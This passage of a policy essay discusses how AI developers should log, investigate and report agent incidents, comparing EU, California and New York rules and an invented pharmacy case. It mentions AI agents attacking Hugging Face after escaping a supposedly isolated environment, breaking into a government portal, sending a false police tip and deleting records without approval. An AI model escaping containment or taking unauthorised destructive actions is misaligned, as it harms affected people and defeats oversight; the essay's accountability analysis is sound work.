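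Developers should also record human overrides, which Earnest did not routinely do. For an agent, the equivalent is an employee approving a risky step, widening the agent's permissions or turning off a safeguard. The inference from Earnest's case to agents is only moderately strong, because people intervene less often when an agent works alone. But a record of who gave Farah's agent permission to delete files would help show who was responsible for her lost records.

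Developers should never replace the true reason for a failure with another that is available, as Earnest's staff sometimes did when the menu lacked the right option. An incident form that requires a cause can lead to the same mistake, so "cause not established" must be an acceptable answer. OpenAI in effect gave that answer when it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation for one agent's conduct. Avoiding this mistake probably matters more for frontier models than for loans, because the true reason is harder to find.

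Complaints should reach someone who can open the log. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson reached staff who could only tell her it was the algorithm, and most of the auditors' test calls in New York City never reached the right department. Developers need a contact for outsiders as well as customers, since an agent can harm people who have never used it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI. The evidence for this practice is strong, because complaints failed to reach the right people in several unrelated industries.

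Developers may not need to run new tests after every credible complaint. One applicant was able to expose iTutorGroup's alleged age limit because a fixed rule works the same way every time. But if an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. They would do better to search the logs for similar cases first and then rerun those.

Finally, a developer that cannot publish secret information should show it to the regulator, as the EU's Court of Justice required in CK's case. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it gave METR unredacted transcripts but let it publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. The practice can therefore work at a frontier developer, at least a willing one.

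### An invented incident

A Dutch pharmacy chain uses an agent from Halden, a fictional developer, to remove duplicate prescriptions from its records. On Monday 1 March 2027 the agent cancels 1,400 prescriptions, most of which are not duplicates. Joost, who has epilepsy, cannot collect his medicine, and by Thursday he is in hospital after a seizure. On Friday his pharmacist calls Halden's incident line and reaches an employee who can open the agent's log.

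| | What Halden preserves | Whom Halden tells | What an outside investigator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | The log, the pharmacy's settings, the model version, and similar logs due for deletion | The pharmacy, and other customers using the agent for the same job | A list of the preserved records |
| First fortnight | The results of every rerun, including those that found nothing | The EU's AI Office, in a first report that may be incomplete | Original logs with codes instead of patients' names, supervised use of the model, interviews with staff |
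| Final report | All these records, for at least five years | The AI Office, the pharmacy and the affected patients | The full report, with permission to publish any disagreement |

On the first day, Halden stops its agents from cancelling prescriptions, and the pharmacy restores the lost prescriptions from a backup and phones the patients. Halden copies the system before changing it so that someone can later test whether the old version would fail again. The pharmacy may have to notify the Dutch data protection authority within 72 hours, since an accidental loss of personal data can count as a breach under the GDPR.

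Over the next two weeks, Halden searches its logs and finds 40 similar jobs at other pharmacies. In two of them the agent also cancelled valid prescriptions, though nobody had complained. Halden's staff then repeat the original job 200 times on a copy of the pharmacy's records, and the agent cancels valid prescriptions in 46 runs. They suspect the cause is a column headed "old", which in fact meant that the prescription came from a previous supplier. After they rename the column, the agent makes the mistake in only 3 of 200 runs.

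The final report can state that the heading contributed to the failure and that a clearer one prevented most of the errors. It should also state that Halden doesn't know why the agent misread the heading in some runs and not others. Giving "data entry error by the pharmacy" as the reason would be convenient but would hide the more important question of why the agent could cancel a prescription without a pharmacist's approval.

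The investigator should choose which logs to examine. On its first two visits to OpenAI, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It received a much fuller set only on its third visit. METR also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts lacked them. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

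### What the law requires

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
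|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authority, or the AI Office if the developer built the system on its own general-purpose model |
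| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, as above | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
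| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

#### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act treats uses such as credit scoring and hiring as high-risk. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the first report can be incomplete and that the provider must investigate. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

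Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions that an employee makes using the system's output. A European in Nadia's position could use this right, but Farah could not, because tidying a shop's records is not a high-risk use.

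It is unclear whether Articles 73 and 86 have any practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for uses such as credit scoring and hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It left the two articles' formal start date of August 2026 unchanged, but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also exempts systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. It is safer to assume that neither article will help a rejected loan applicant before December 2027, and an applicant assessed with an older model may have to wait longer.

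Under the AI Act, banks will have less to report than other companies. A&O Shearman notes that in financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, trigger additional reports.

#### Frontier models in the EU

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to track and document relevant information, report incidents and correct the problem, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the code, a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also requires a root cause analysis but does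 not specify how to carry one out.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that the scope of these duties is uncertain. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required this but may not cover future incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. About 5% of the agents in the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If all of them had used the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the attack.

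OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases.

The Act also does not state exactly how severe an incident must be to count as serious, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of the terms in its definition of a serious incident are undefined or unclear. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The Commission knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

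The AI Office can order access, explanations and the preservation of data for systems that a developer builds on its own model, but the order would come too late if the developer had already deleted the log.

#### California and New York

The two state laws are aimed at disasters. The Medicare break-in and the false police tip would probably not count under either, because nobody was hurt. Joost's seizure might count if a court decided that an agent misreading a column heading was a "loss of control", though Halden's lawyers would surely dispute that. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it could miss a capable model trained more efficiently.

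New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, but the required reports can contain very little. IRMI lists four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could comply without supplying a log, a model version or a cause. The reports will go to the department that investigated the Apple Card, which has experience demanding records from companies.

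Members of the public can also report incidents in California and New York, so a hospital or a hacked company wouldn't have to wait for the developer to report one. But individuals cannot sue under New York's law, and Davis Polk notes that the state's new office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports. California plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries.

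The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, could improve outsiders' access to evidence. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a profession of independent auditors, when developers now have most of the expertise. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

### Objections to keeping this much

Logs contain private information. Joost's log shows that he has epilepsy, and many people tell chatbots far more. Deleting logs quickly would protect people's privacy, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic took about two months to find the false police tip. A 30-day limit could have destroyed the evidence of both. Developers could instead keep full logs of consequential actions for 90 days, then delete them unless a complaint or incident requires keeping them. They could delete ordinary conversations sooner, though this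 would lose some evidence in cases like the ones against ChatGPT, where the harm allegedly came from the conversation itself.

Analyzing logs costs much more than storing them. If the log of one run takes up 2 megabytes, a million logs take up 2 terabytes, which would cost $50 a month to store at $25 per terabyte. In six days of analysis, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and the AI agents that helped it still made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart. A developer should therefore investigate only serious or repeated failures this thoroughly.

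Keeping old models is a security risk. Someone could steal the model that attacked Hugging Face and use it again, so OpenAI had a good reason to lock it away. A developer could let investigators run such a model on computers with no outside connection, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. With the most dangerous models, investigators may have to rely on the logs alone.

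Many of the lessons about records from the student loan scorecard also apply to agents, because they concern the companies rather than their models. Employees will choose a convenient reason whether the model is simple or complex, and messages can go to the wrong inbox in any industry. Sceptics are largely right, though, that the tests used on the scorecard teach us little about agents. A regression on loan approvals would not have explained why an agent broke into a government portal.

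### No-blame inquiries or enforcement?

A developer's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible, because a candid note about a failure could become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation has long partly addressed this problem through international rules under which accident investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand flight recorders and testimony, and the manufacturer's engineers help it establish the facts. The NTSB cannot fine anyone. Nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though its investigators' factual findings are admissible.

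When the NTSB investigates an accident, a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can still punish airlines that break the rules, and victims' families can still sue.

METR's work at OpenAI resembled an NTSB inquiry without the legal powers. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR admitted it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not depend on being invited back.

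A no-blame inquiry alone would have done little for the applicants iTutorGroup rejected, who were paid because the EEOC sued. Such inquiries also work better for plane crashes, which are hard to hide, than for failures only the developer knows about. A developer has little reason to report those failures if there is no penalty for hiding them, but heavy penalties for every failure would also discourage reporting. Regulators should therefore punish a developer more severely for hiding an incident or destroying a log than for a failure it reports promptly.

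Regulation B, a US lending rule, already protects some candour by giving lenders a privilege for voluntary tests. A similar rule could protect a developer's own analysis after a failure while leaving the logs available to courts. Messages sent before the failure, like those in which Earnest's employees discussed biased underwriting, should also remain available.

Under such a rule, Joost's lawyers could use the log to prove that the agent cancelled his prescription without a pharmacist's approval, but they could not use an engineer's later admission that Halden should have prevented it. Joost would lose some useful evidence, which would be fair only if the law also required Halden to keep the log and report what happened.
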